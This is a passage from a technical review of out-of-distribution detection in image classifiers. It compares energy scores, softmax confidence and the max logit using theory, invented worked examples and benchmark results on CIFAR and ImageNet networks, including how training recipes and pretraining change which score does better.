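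| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.0000 | −2.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 1.0000 | −32.0 | 18.0 |

An input of 10 is eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, so it is extremely unlikely, but it has by far the highest negative energy. Softmax confidence also fails there. Between 0 and 2, energy and density agree on which inputs are more typical. In this example, energy is therefore a good guide to unfamiliar inputs that fall between the classes, but it is misleading for those that lie beyond them.

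For real networks, Morteza and Li fit the Gaussians to the features just before the last layer, so GEM measures the density of features instead of images. On CIFAR-100, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, GEM wrongly accepted 57.0% of unfamiliar ones, while ordinary energy accepted 73.6%. On CIFAR-10, GEM accepted more unfamiliar images than ordinary energy did, 37.2% against 33.0%, although its AUROC was slightly higher. Restoring the missing term can help, but the guarantee assumes Gaussian features, and real features are only roughly Gaussian.

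### Far from the training data

Something similar to the runaway energy at x = 10 happens in deep networks. Many of them use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that such networks become arbitrarily confident as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

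A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, then beyond some point αx stays in a single region, where the logit for class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k. The gaps between logits then grow linearly with α, so softmax confidence approaches 1. The proof requires that no two classes have the same linear part v_k in any region, which is almost always true of trained networks. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only delays the effect.

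The theorem is about softmax confidence, and energy can behave differently. If the top logit grows with α, energy falls without limit and the distant input looks extremely familiar. If all the logits fall as α grows, energy rises, as it should. For example, if a model's two logits change by −1 and −3 for each unit of α, softmax confidence still approaches 1, but energy rises steadily.

*Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann, 2024) shows that energy does not define a probability density in feature space. Let z be the features before the last layer, so that the logit of class y is f_y = w_y · z + b_y. Wherever w_y · z is at least zero, exp f_y is at least exp b_y. This region is half of the space and has infinite volume, so the integral of exp f_y over it is infinite. The normalizing constant Z is therefore infinite too, and exp(−E)/Z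 is not a density. Many networks produce only non-negative features, but restricting the integral to those does not help if any class gives any feature a positive weight.

Their remedy adds a Gaussian term for each class, fitted to the training features. Far from the data, a logit grows at most in proportion to distance, while the logarithm of a Gaussian falls with the square of distance, so the Gaussian term eventually dominates. They prove that the corrected energy has a finite Z and that its density approaches zero far from the data. A finite Z makes the density valid but doesn't guarantee that it is accurate.

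Neither result applies directly to image inputs. Pixel values have fixed limits, so an image can't be scaled indefinitely, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Within those limits, the logits are bounded and Z is finite. The objection is more serious for data with no natural limits, such as some sensor readings, and for any argument that treats energy as a density over features.

### Why energy often works anyway

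The argument from c(x) shows that the loss permits almost any energy, but a network computes every input's logits with the same weights, which may limit the energies it learns.

The last layer restricts c(x) considerably. For one example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight vector w_k is (p_k − 1)z for the true class and p_k z for the others. These gradients sum to zero across classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the class weight vectors. Most training also uses weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step and so pulls that sum towards zero. The gradients for the constants b_k also sum to zero. The mean logit therefore tends to stay small for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This fits the finding by Liang, Hou and colleagues that the two groups often have similar mean logits.

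If the mean logit is exactly zero, the level of the logits is no longer free. Averaging log p_i(x) = f_i(x) + E(x) over the classes gives:

−E(x) = mean logit − mean of log p_i(x)

When the logits average zero, energy depends only on the softmax probabilities. It uses all of them, while softmax confidence uses only the largest. Energy is then lower when the logits are more spread out, so treating low energy as a sign of familiarity requires a reason why familiar inputs should have more widely spread logits.

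Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, investigated why softmax confidence detects unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 75% to 99% on common benchmarks when much theory suggests it should fail. They examined the last layers of several trained networks and found that the constants were small and that the class weight vectors had similar lengths and pointed in roughly evenly spread directions, so the vectors added up to about zero.

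Each logit is the product of the feature vector's length, the length of the class's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The network learns features that distinguish its classes, such as the shape of a cat's ears. An unfamiliar image rarely contains many of these features, so its feature vector tends to be short. The features it does contain usually occur in an unusual combination, so the vector doesn't point closely towards any class's weight vector. Pearce and colleagues measured both effects in trained networks.

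A simplified model of theirs shows the effect on the scores. Suppose there are ten classes with weight vectors of length 1, and every class except the top one has a cosine of −1/9. A familiar image with a feature length of 12 and a top cosine of 0.9 has a softmax confidence of 0.99995 and a negative energy of 10.8. An unfamiliar image with a feature length of 6 and a top cosine of 0.6 has a confidence of 0.89 and a negative energy of 3.7. Both scores rank the images correctly without using any information about density.

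This also explains why simple examples can mislead. In two dimensions, the easiest way to make an outlier is to move a point far from the centre, as with x = 10 above. But unfamiliar photographs have the same range of pixel values as familiar ones, and a deep network tends to shrink their features instead of magnifying them. These features end up nearer the middle of feature space, where energy is high and confidence is low.

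Pearce and colleagues tested the two parts of their explanation separately. To test the arrangement of the weight vectors, they fixed the last layer of a small network in various positions and trained the rest to recognise three handwritten digits. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every case, but softmax confidence detected pictures of clothing well only when the vectors were evenly spread or free to move during training.

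To test the filtering effect, researchers trained a network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, then gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence all contained recognisable traces of the digits. Selecting for high confidence had effectively picked out the noise that contained features the network had learned.

Their experiments used softmax confidence, so the case for energy is partly inferred from the same mechanism. The results of Hein and colleagues also apply to energy if the mean logit stays at zero. As the gaps between logits grow, the top logit has to grow too, so energy falls without limit along almost every ray.

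### Inputs that the features cannot tell apart

Low energy therefore indicates that an input strongly shows the features of some class. An input can do this without resembling the training data, because the network may ignore whatever makes it unusual. Suppose the classifier of cats, dogs and horses receives a photograph of a toy cat on wheels. Wheels never helped to tell the three animals apart, so the network may have no feature for them and may give the photograph the same logits as a real cat.

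Pearce and colleagues estimated how often this happens. They trained networks on each of five image datasets in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. A score based on the softmax probabilities had an average AUROC of 88.4%, and a Gaussian density fitted to the last features averaged 92.6%. They attributed the 4.2-point difference to problems in the softmax, such as high confidence far from the data, and the remaining 7.4 points below a perfect 100% to overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images. The 7.4 points include any error in the fitted density, so they may overstate the overlap. But no score computed from the last features, including energy, can separate two images with identical features.

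The overlap almost disappeared for a network trained on ImageNet and then adapted to satellite images, medical images, pets, flowers and beans. The density score then averaged 100.0%. The test was easy because those five subjects look very different from one another, but a network with broader training also has more features that can distinguish unfamiliar inputs.

Even when an unfamiliar input's features differ from those of familiar inputs, the last layer can remove most of the difference. If the features differ only in directions the last layer mostly ignores, the logits hardly change. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves a limit on how much energy can change in this case. Energy can change no more than the logits do, because its gradient is the list of probabilities with the sign reversed, and that list has a length of at most 1. The paper gives a similar limit for softmax confidence,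 so both scores barely distinguish these inputs from familiar ones.

The underlying idea, known as the familiarity hypothesis, is that detectors respond to missing familiar features rather than to new ones. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors therefore consistently miss inputs that are unusual because they contain something new, and reports fewer misses after adding a measure of what the known features fail to explain. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to small weights in the last layer, which help separate the known classes but suppress information that could reveal an unknown one. Its detector uses the features from both before and after those weights are applied, and removing either set made it worse. An engineer can't use this method with only the logits, because they no longer contain the suppressed information.

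## How much does energy gain on standard convolutional networks?

On standard convolutional networks, replacing softmax confidence with energy usually changes AUROC by less than one percentage point. The gain rises to two to four points for inputs very different from the training data when the classifier often splits its probability between similar classes. FPR95 can change by ten points or more, but whether it improves depends on which version of FPR95 the researchers use.

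### The 2020 experiment

Liu and colleagues first compared the two scores on a WideResNet, a convolutional network with many filters in each layer. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, without the extra training on outlier data that they also tried, and they computed both scores from the same logits. Of the six sets of unfamiliar images, one showed textures, one showed house numbers (SVHN) and four showed mostly scenes. FPR95 here is the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted.

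| Unfamiliar images | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28% | 52.79% | 88.50% | 85.22% |
| SVHN | 48.49% | 35.59% | 91.89% | 90.96% |
| Places365 | 59.48% | 40.14% | 88.20% | 89.89% |
| LSUN-Crop | 30.80% | 8.26% | 95.65% | 98.35% |
| LSUN-Resize | 52.15% | 27.58% | 91.37% | 94.24% |
| iSUN | 56.03% | 33.68% | 89.83% | 92.62% |
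| Average | 51.04% | 33.01% | 90.90% | 91.88% |

The average FPR95 fell by 18 points, and this result made the method well known. The average AUROC rose by only one point, and AUROC fell on SVHN and Textures.

On CIFAR-100, using energy instead of softmax confidence lowered the average FPR95 from 80.41% to 73.60% and raised the AUROC from 75.53% to 79.56%. About three quarters of the drop in FPR95 came from LSUN-Crop, where it fell from 66.54% to 35.32%. The average across the other five sets fell only from 83.2% to 81.3%. On a network trained to read house numbers, energy had an average FPR95 of 13.83%, against 22.52% for softmax confidence, and a higher AUROC on all six unfamiliar sets.

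These results come from one trained network per dataset. Liu and colleagues averaged over ten random batches of test images, which doesn't measure how much the scores would change if they retrained the network. The results also depend on the choice of test images. On CIFAR-10, energy reduced FPR95 most on LSUN-Resize, which Zhang and colleagues leave out of OpenOOD v1.5 because obvious artifacts make its images trivial to detect.

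Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tested ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on the same six sources of unfamiliar images and averaged the results over five runs. The AUROC was 93.41% for softmax confidence and 94.53% for energy, so energy again gained about one point on average. Energy also scored higher on SVHN, by 1.0 point, and on Textures, by 0.3 points, which suggests that its losses on those two sources were specific to Liu's network.

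### How FPR95 can improve while AUROC gets worse

Liu's version of FPR95 depends on a threshold set by the lowest-scoring 5% of familiar images, while AUROC depends on all of them. An invented example with twenty images of each kind shows how the two can disagree:

| Images | Number | Softmax confidence | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, clear | 18 | 0.999 | 10 |
| Familiar, ambiguous | 2 | 0.50 | 10 |
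| Unfamiliar, weak and ambiguous | 8 | 0.40 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar, weak | 9 | 0.90 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar, strong | 3 | 0.90 | 13 |

To accept at least nineteen familiar images, a softmax detector must accept the two ambiguous ones, which requires a threshold below 0.50. At that threshold, it also accepts twelve of the twenty unfamiliar images, so its FPR95 is 60%. An energy detector can use a threshold just below 10, where the only unfamiliar images it accepts are the three strong ones, so its FPR95 is 15%.

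AUROC reverses the order of the two scores, with softmax confidence at 94% and energy at 85%. Softmax confidence ranks the eighteen clear familiar images above all twenty unfamiliar ones and the two ambiguous familiar images above eight of the unfamiliar ones, so 376 of the 400 pairs are in the right order. Energy ranks every familiar image below the three strong unfamiliar ones and above the other seventeen, so 340 pairs are in the right order.

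Something like this probably happened with the textures. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 5.16% of its test images, so the least confident 5% of familiar images probably included many that were ambiguous, such as cats that look like dogs. Energy does not penalise an image for having two strong classes, so the threshold could be stricter. But if some textures also produced very strong logits, they would rank above many ordinary familiar images and lower the AUROC.

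The reverse happened on CIFAR-100 with SVHN as the unfamiliar set, where energy raised the AUROC from 71.44% to 73.99% but slightly worsened FPR95, from 84.59% to 85.82%. More of the SVHN house numbers scored below typical familiar images, but slightly fewer scored below the cutoff that 95% of familiar images pass.

Energy can detect unfamiliar images better than softmax confidence only by ranking the images differently. Spreading out the scores isn't enough, although Liu and colleagues offer this as another explanation for energy's advantage. Their histograms show softmax confidence bunched near 1 for both familiar and unfamiliar images, while the energies are spread out smoothly, and they argue that this makes the two groups easier to distinguish. But replacing each confidence p with −log(1 − p) would also spread out the values near 1, and it would leave the images in the same order, with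 the same AUROC and FPR95.

### Repeated runs on near and far inputs

OpenOOD v1.5 gives a better estimate of the typical gain. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 three times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For the full ImageNet (ImageNet-1K), they used one published ResNet-50.

The near inputs for both ImageNet versions come from SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other categories of a larger ImageNet collection, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-selected images. The far inputs are nature photographs, textures and a varied set called OpenImage-O. The table gives the average AUROC, with the standard deviation across the three runs where available.

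| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Softmax confidence | Energy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 87.58 ± 0.46 | −0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.73 ± 0.43 | 91.21 ± 0.92 | +0.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.27 ± 0.11 | 80.91 ± 0.08 | +0.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.76 ± 0.44 | 79.77 ± 0.61 | +2.01 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34 ± 0.06 | 82.50 ± 0.05 | −0.84 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.13 ± 0.09 | 90.86 ± 0.21 | +0.73 |
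| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.02 | 75.89 | −0.13 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 85.23 | 89.47 | +4.24 |

Energy was ahead on far inputs in all four cases, but on near inputs only for CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-10, both differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so neither score is clearly better. The small gain on far inputs comes almost entirely from one dataset. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) retested both scores on the CIFAR networks that OpenOOD provides. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the AUROC was 94.26% with energy and 92.53% with softmax confidence. On the other three far sets, the difference was about half a percentage point or less, and energy had the lower AUROC on two of them.

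The differences on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 are several times larger than the variation between runs. On ImageNet-200, softmax confidence therefore seems to be better for near inputs and energy for far ones. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. Both scores come from the same networks, so comparing them within each run would be a more precise test than comparing their separate averages.

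The ImageNet-1K results come from a single run. The difference of 0.13 points on near inputs is too small to mean much, but the difference of 4.24 points on far inputs is much larger than any standard deviation in the table. Wang and colleagues also found no gain on near inputs when they tested a ResNet-50 on categories outside ImageNet-1K. On their harder categories, the AUROC was 75.01% for softmax confidence and 74.96% for energy. On the easier ones, it was 80.16% for softmax confidence and 79.76% for energy.

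### Opposite results from the two versions of FPR95

Energy and softmax confidence have nearly the same AUROC on CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD v1.5, but their error rates are very different. Krumpl and colleagues use Liu's version of FPR95. *RankOOD* (2025), a paper on another detector, reports error rates on the same benchmark using OpenOOD's version, which counts familiar images wrongly flagged as unfamiliar.

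| Unfamiliar inputs | Error rate | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Unfamiliar images accepted | 58.7% | 47.8% |
| Near | Familiar images flagged | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| Far | Unfamiliar images accepted | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Far | Familiar images flagged | 31.7% | 41.7% |

Energy reduces one error rate by 11 to 15 points and increases the other by 10 to 13. The invented example has the same pattern. Flagging nineteen of the twenty unfamiliar images by energy requires raising the threshold to 13, which also flags all twenty familiar images. A softmax confidence threshold of 0.90 flags every unfamiliar image and only the two ambiguous familiar ones.

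OpenOOD's version of FPR95 depends on the highest-scoring unfamiliar images, so a few with very high scores can make the result much worse. On these networks, energy would help an engineer who sets the threshold from familiar data, as is usual, but softmax confidence would be better for one who needs to catch nearly every unfamiliar image.

The large improvement in Liu's version of FPR95 does not extend to CIFAR-100. In the rerun by Krumpl and colleagues, the rate fell from 77.2% to 77.1% on near inputs and from 81.6% to 81.0% on far ones. Liu's own CIFAR-100 results agree with this once LSUN-Crop is excluded.

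Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reran softmax confidence on OpenOOD's three CIFAR-10 networks and reproduced the baseline error rates to within 0.02 points. Because the rerun used the same networks, it checks only the calculations, not whether a newly trained network would behave the same way.

### Why similar classes favour energy

Similar classes lower the softmax confidence of familiar images. Hendrycks and colleagues used this to explain the max logit's advantage over softmax confidence, and the same explanation applies to energy.

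Suppose an ImageNet classifier gives a photograph of a husky logits of 15 for five similar breeds and 3 for the other 995 classes. The photograph's softmax confidence is only 20%, but its negative energy is 16.6. If an unfamiliar image gets a logit of 10 for one class and 3 for the other 999, its softmax confidence is 52% and its negative energy is 10.6. Softmax confidence therefore ranks the unfamiliar image as more familiar than the husky, while energy ranks them correctly.

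This may also be why the gain disappears on near inputs. A dog whose breed isn't among the 1,000 classes may produce strong logits for the same five breeds, and it would then score as highly on energy as the husky. Softmax confidence would be low for both dogs.

The number of classes is only a rough guide to how often this happens. ImageNet-200 has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100, yet energy's gain on far inputs was 0.73 points there and 2.01 on CIFAR-100. The gains follow the classifiers' accuracy more closely:

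| Training data | Classes | Accuracy | Energy's gain on far inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.06% | 0.48 |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 | 86.37% | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 77.25% | 2.01 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 76.18% | 4.24 |

Low accuracy usually means that the classifier cannot reliably tell many familiar images apart, as the explanation requires. But four benchmarks with different images and two kinds of network are not enough to establish the relationship.

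### How much of the gain needs the level of the logits?

A comparison in OpenOOD v1.5 is evidence that energy's gain on ImageNet doesn't come entirely from the level of the logits, which softmax confidence discards. In temperature scaling, engineers use familiar data to choose a softmax temperature that makes the probabilities match the classifier's actual accuracy. The resulting confidence still depends only on the gaps between logits.

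| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Softmax confidence | Temperature-scaled softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34% | 83.69% | 82.50% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.13% | 90.82% | 90.86% |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.02% | 77.14% | 75.89% |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 85.23% | 87.56% | 89.47% |

On ImageNet-200, temperature scaling achieved almost all of energy's gain on far inputs and beat energy by more than a point on near ones. On ImageNet-1K, it achieved just over half of energy's gain on far inputs and again beat energy on near ones. Much of energy's advantage over ordinary softmax confidence therefore seems to come from the baseline's poorly chosen temperature.

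A later comparison by Liang and colleagues, who proposed LogitGap, reduces energy's advantage further. They tested both scores on a ResNet-50 with the same five ImageNet test sets, and the average AUROC was 84.62% for softmax confidence and 84.03% for energy. Their energy results match OpenOOD's to within 0.01 points on both near and far inputs, so they almost certainly used the same network. But their softmax confidence reached 89.3% on far inputs, compared with 85.23% in OpenOOD, which shrinks energy's lead there from 4.2 points to 0.2. A different temperature could explain the higher softmax result, since the network appears to be unchanged.

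### The max logit obtains nearly the same gain

The max logit alone does about as well as energy, so energy's improvement also doesn't depend on summing over the classes. In OpenOOD v1.5, the max logit had an AUROC of 89.57% on far inputs for ImageNet-1K, against 89.47% for energy, and 76.46% on near inputs, against 75.89%. On ImageNet-200, the max logit was ahead by 0.40 points on near inputs and 0.25 on far ones. On CIFAR-10, energy was ahead by about 0.1 points or less, well within the variation between runs. On far inputs for CIFAR-100, Krumpl and colleagues found 79.8% for both.

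The error rates of energy and the max logit are just as close. Under OpenOOD's definition, energy's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 61.34% for near inputs and 41.69% for far ones. For the max logit, *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) reports 61.32% on near inputs, and *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) reports 41.68% on far ones.

Negative energy is m + r, so these results mean that adding the ambiguity term r barely improves detection on the CIFAR networks and slightly harms it on the ImageNet ones. In the husky example, the max logits of 15 and 10 already rank the two images correctly.

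Hendrycks and colleagues had seen a similar gain from the max logit before the energy score appeared. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it raised the AUROC from 80% to 87% for textures, from 79% to 83% for Places365 and from 75% to 77% for LSUN. But for one kind of artificial noise, in which every pixel takes one of two extreme values, the AUROC fell from 89% to 79%. Wang and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 average of 94.38% for the max logit and 94.53% for energy. They recommend the max logit after considering the variation across all their tests.

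The two scores do not match this closely on every convolutional network. Krumpl and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 with a different set of published weights, and included some unfamiliar images further from ImageNet. The average AUROC was 77.94% for softmax confidence, 70.21% for the max logit and 41.68% for energy, which is worse than chance. Most of energy's shortfall must come from the other classes' logits, because the max logit ignores them and did far better. OpenOOD v1.5 used the same architecture, so knowing the architecture is not enough to predict which score will work. The order of the scores also changed across the four ImageNet networks that Gursoy and Mansard compared.

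## Why does softmax confidence win on some networks?

Softmax confidence tends to beat energy on networks whose training kept their logits small. The training recipe seems to matter more than whether the network is convolutional or a transformer, and pretraining on a larger image collection usually improves energy relative to softmax confidence. Researchers have not yet isolated the effect of each training choice, so an engineer still has to test both scores on the particular network.

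### Four networks on the same images

Gursoy and Mansard provide the clearest example of the reversal. They tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and RegNet, and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes each patch using information from the others. All four networks sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table gives FPR95 as OpenOOD defines it, which is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

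| Network | iNaturalist (far), softmax | iNaturalist, energy | NINCO (near), softmax | NINCO, energy | SSB-hard (near), softmax | SSB-hard, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 43.34% | 31.34% | 56.84% | 60.61% | 74.48% | 76.54% |
| RegNet | 28.12% | 7.71% | 48.49% | 42.51% | 65.38% | 62.06% |
| ViT-B/16 | 42.40% | 83.56% | 77.28% | 94.14% | 86.41% | 92.24% |
| Swin-T | 37.31% | 61.52% | 61.21% | 79.16% | 80.90% | 87.45% |

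On iNaturalist, energy has a lower error rate than softmax confidence on ResNet-50 (by 12 points) and RegNet (by 20), but a higher one on ViT-B/16 (by 41) and Swin-T (by 24). On near inputs, energy does better only on RegNet.

This version of FPR95 tends to put energy at a disadvantage, but the better method also changes with the network when measured by AUROC. On iNaturalist, switching from softmax confidence to energy raises AUROC from 94.7% to 98.3% on RegNet but lowers it from 88.2% to 79.3% on ViT-B/16.

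The SSB-hard figures deserve less weight than the others. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from that set and found an object from one of ImageNet's classes in 41.6% of them. A detector that accepts such an image is right, but the benchmark counts it as a mistake. The share was 2.5% for the iNaturalist images. The three researchers built NINCO as a cleaner set of near inputs and checked every image by hand.

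On ViT-B/16 with NINCO, the AUROC is 66.0% for energy, 72.4% for the max logit and 78.1% for softmax confidence. The max logit drops the other classes' contribution to energy, which closes about half of the gap between energy and softmax confidence. Softmax confidence closes the rest by ignoring the overall level of the logits and penalising ambiguity.

### Other copies of the same architectures

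Results from other copies of the same architectures contradict the pattern the table suggests, that energy suits convolutional networks and softmax confidence suits transformers.

The average AUROCs for Gursoy and Mansard's ResNet-50 are within 0.01 points of those for the ResNet-50 in OpenOOD v1.5, so the two are almost certainly the same network. Its accuracy is about 76.2%, which is what the original ResNet-50 recipe produces. Energy detected far inputs better than softmax confidence did on this network, but it did worse than chance on the ResNet-50 that Krumpl's group tested, which used different published weights.

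Two vision transformers with nearly equal accuracy show a similar contrast. In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) report an accuracy of 81.14% for a ViT-B/16. Its softmax results match Gursoy and Mansard's to the second decimal, so both groups probably used the same network. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested another base-size vision transformer, with an accuracy of 81.1% and no pretraining beyond ImageNet. On NINCO, switching from softmax confidence to energy lowered the AUROC from 78.1% to 66.0% on the first network and raised it from 81.4% to 84.2% on the second. The second network takes larger images, and Bitterwolf and colleagues averaged over NINCO's 64 classes, but neither difference seems enough to reverse the effect of switching.

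Shijo and colleagues also found disagreement among convolutional networks. They averaged FPR95 over six sets of unfamiliar images but did not specify which group counts as positive.

| Network | Type | Softmax confidence | Max logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | Convolutional | 77.82% | 80.26% | 86.06% |
| MobileNetV3 | Convolutional | 74.95% | 66.39% | 64.33% |
| Swin Transformer | Transformer | 54.19% | 47.94% | 48.67% |

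Energy did worse than softmax confidence on one convolutional network and better on the other. It also did better on this Swin Transformer, whereas Gursoy and Mansard found that it did worse on the smaller Swin-T. Measured by AUROC, though, softmax confidence and the max logit were almost equal on the larger Swin, at 83.7% and 83.6%.

Accuracy doesn't explain the pattern either. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested two ConvNeXt models, which are modern convolutional networks, with accuracies of 84.1% and 84.4%. When energy replaced softmax confidence, the share of unfamiliar images accepted fell by 9 points on the first and rose by 24 points on the second. Only the first had been pretrained on a larger dataset.

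### Pretraining on more images

That larger collection, ImageNet-21K, has about 21,000 categories. Developers first train a network to classify those, then fine-tune it on the usual 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested several architectures with and without the ImageNet-21K training. The table gives the share of NINCO images wrongly accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

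| Network | No pretraining, softmax | No pretraining, energy | Pretrained, softmax | Pretrained, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 69.5% | 68.1% | 51.9% | 36.9% |
| SwinV2-B | 69.9% | 72.2% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| DeiT3-B | 67.3% | 87.6% | 61.8% | 56.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 64.7% | 89.1% | 47.2% | 43.3% |
| BiT | 78.8% | 82.9% | 67.8% | 63.2% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 65.3% | 74.5% | 50.7% | 54.1% |

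The first three are transformers and the last three are convolutional. In every row, energy does better relative to softmax confidence with pretraining than without it. Across the whole study, energy had a lower error rate than softmax confidence on eight of nine networks pretrained only on ImageNet-21K, but on only one of twelve without pretraining.

Energy had a higher AUROC than softmax confidence on only four of the nine pretrained networks. On the pretrained DeiT3-B in the table, switching from softmax confidence to energy lowered the error rate by 5.5 points but also lowered the AUROC from 81.1% to 74.9%. An engineer who sets the threshold from familiar data would still do better with energy on that network, at least at the threshold where the error rate was measured.

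Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped between NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and those that don't. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the pretrained networks had already seen some of the "unfamiliar" categories.

Pretrained networks often use a different training recipe, so comparing them with networks that weren't pretrained doesn't isolate the effect of the extra images. For example, ConvNeXt training on ImageNet alone used mixup and CutMix, two ways of blending training images, but fine-tuning the pretrained version used neither. Part of the energy score's improvement may therefore come from fine-tuning without blended images.

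Shijo's results may fit the same pattern. The two networks on which energy scores worked better, the MobileNetV3 and the Swin Transformer, may be the ones that had extra pretraining. Their accuracies, 77.90% and 85.27%, are close to those of public versions pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while versions without that pretraining reach roughly 75.8% and 83.5%.

Gursoy and Mansard's RegNet is a possible further case. A nearest-neighbour detector would need 15.5 GB to store its features for all 1.28 million training images, which implies about 3,000 features per image. The machine learning library PyTorch offers a RegNet of that width both with and without pretraining on billions of Instagram photographs. Energy's AUROC of 91.7% on NINCO is well above 84.2%, the best that Bitterwolf and colleagues found without pretraining.

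More pretraining data doesn't always help energy scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested four public vision transformers that others had fine-tuned from CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images or more. Energy had a lower AUROC than softmax confidence on all four, by 13 to 14 points on the two that went straight from CLIP to ImageNet and by 3 to 8 points on the two with an intermediate stage on 12,000 ImageNet categories. This suggests that the kind of pretraining matters more than the number of images.

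### Training that keeps the logits small

Ordinary cross-entropy always rewards a network for widening the gap between the true class's logit and the others. Many modern recipes remove that incentive. The simplest method is label smoothing, which replaces the target of 100% for the true class with a slightly lower one. With smoothing strength α and K classes, the target is 1 − α + α/K for the true class and α/K for each other class. The loss is lowest when the softmax probabilities equal these targets, which fixes the gap between the true class's logit and the rest:

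gap = log[(1 − α + α/K) / (α/K)]

For α = 0.1, a common setting, the loss is lowest when the gap is 9.1 with 1,000 classes and 4.5 with 10. Widening the gap beyond that now increases the loss.

Mixup and CutMix have a similar effect. Mixup blends two training images and trains the network to divide its probability between their classes in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a piece of one image onto another and divides the probability according to the area each image covers. Both methods penalize the network for putting all its probability on one class.

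Small logits are a particular problem for energy scores when there are many classes. The invented example below has 1,000 classes. In the last two rows, every logit is twice as large.

| Image | Top logit | Each of the other 999 | Softmax confidence | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 7 | 0 | 0.52 | 7.6 |
| Unfamiliar | 5 | 1 | 0.05 | 8.0 |
| Familiar, doubled | 14 | 0 | 0.999 | 14.0 |
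| Unfamiliar, doubled | 10 | 2 | 0.75 | 10.3 |

With the smaller logits, the other 999 classes contribute far more to the unfamiliar image's energy than its top class does, so energy ranks the two images in the wrong order. Doubling the logits corrects the order because the top class then dominates the sum. Softmax confidence ranks the images correctly in both cases.

The example requires the wrong classes to have higher logits on unfamiliar images, as happens in some networks. When Shijo and colleagues used the logit at each rank as a separate score, the AUROC on their Swin Transformer was very low around the 200th-largest logit, which means logits near that rank tended to be higher on unfamiliar images.

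Doubling the logits gives the same ranking as halving the temperature in the energy formula, so a lower temperature might recover some of the lost performance. As the temperature approaches zero, the ranking approaches that of the max logit, which on ViT-B/16 did better than energy but still worse than softmax confidence.

#### Experiments on label smoothing and mixup

*Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) provides the simplest controlled test, since it varied only the strength of label smoothing. Smoothing improved accuracy and calibration, but it always harmed the detection of unfamiliar images, and stronger smoothing did more harm. The paper's explanation is that smoothing pulls the network's output towards equal probabilities, which partly trains it to treat familiar images as unfamiliar.

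*Well-classified Examples are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tests a loss that keeps rewarding a network for becoming more confident on examples it already classifies correctly. With label smoothing in both cases, handwritten MNIST digits had an average energy of −4 under ordinary cross-entropy and −12.6 under the new loss. Energy away from the digits stayed near zero under both. With pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images, the new loss reduced FPR95 from 8.10% to 0.95%. Restoring large logits therefore made unfamiliar images easier to detect, at least on this easy test.

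Neither experiment shows whether label smoothing harms energy more than softmax confidence. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) compares the two scores on a different task, flagging familiar images that the network misclassifies. Energy did much worse than softmax confidence, and smoothing harmed both. The paper leaves the effect of smoothing on detecting unfamiliar inputs to future work.

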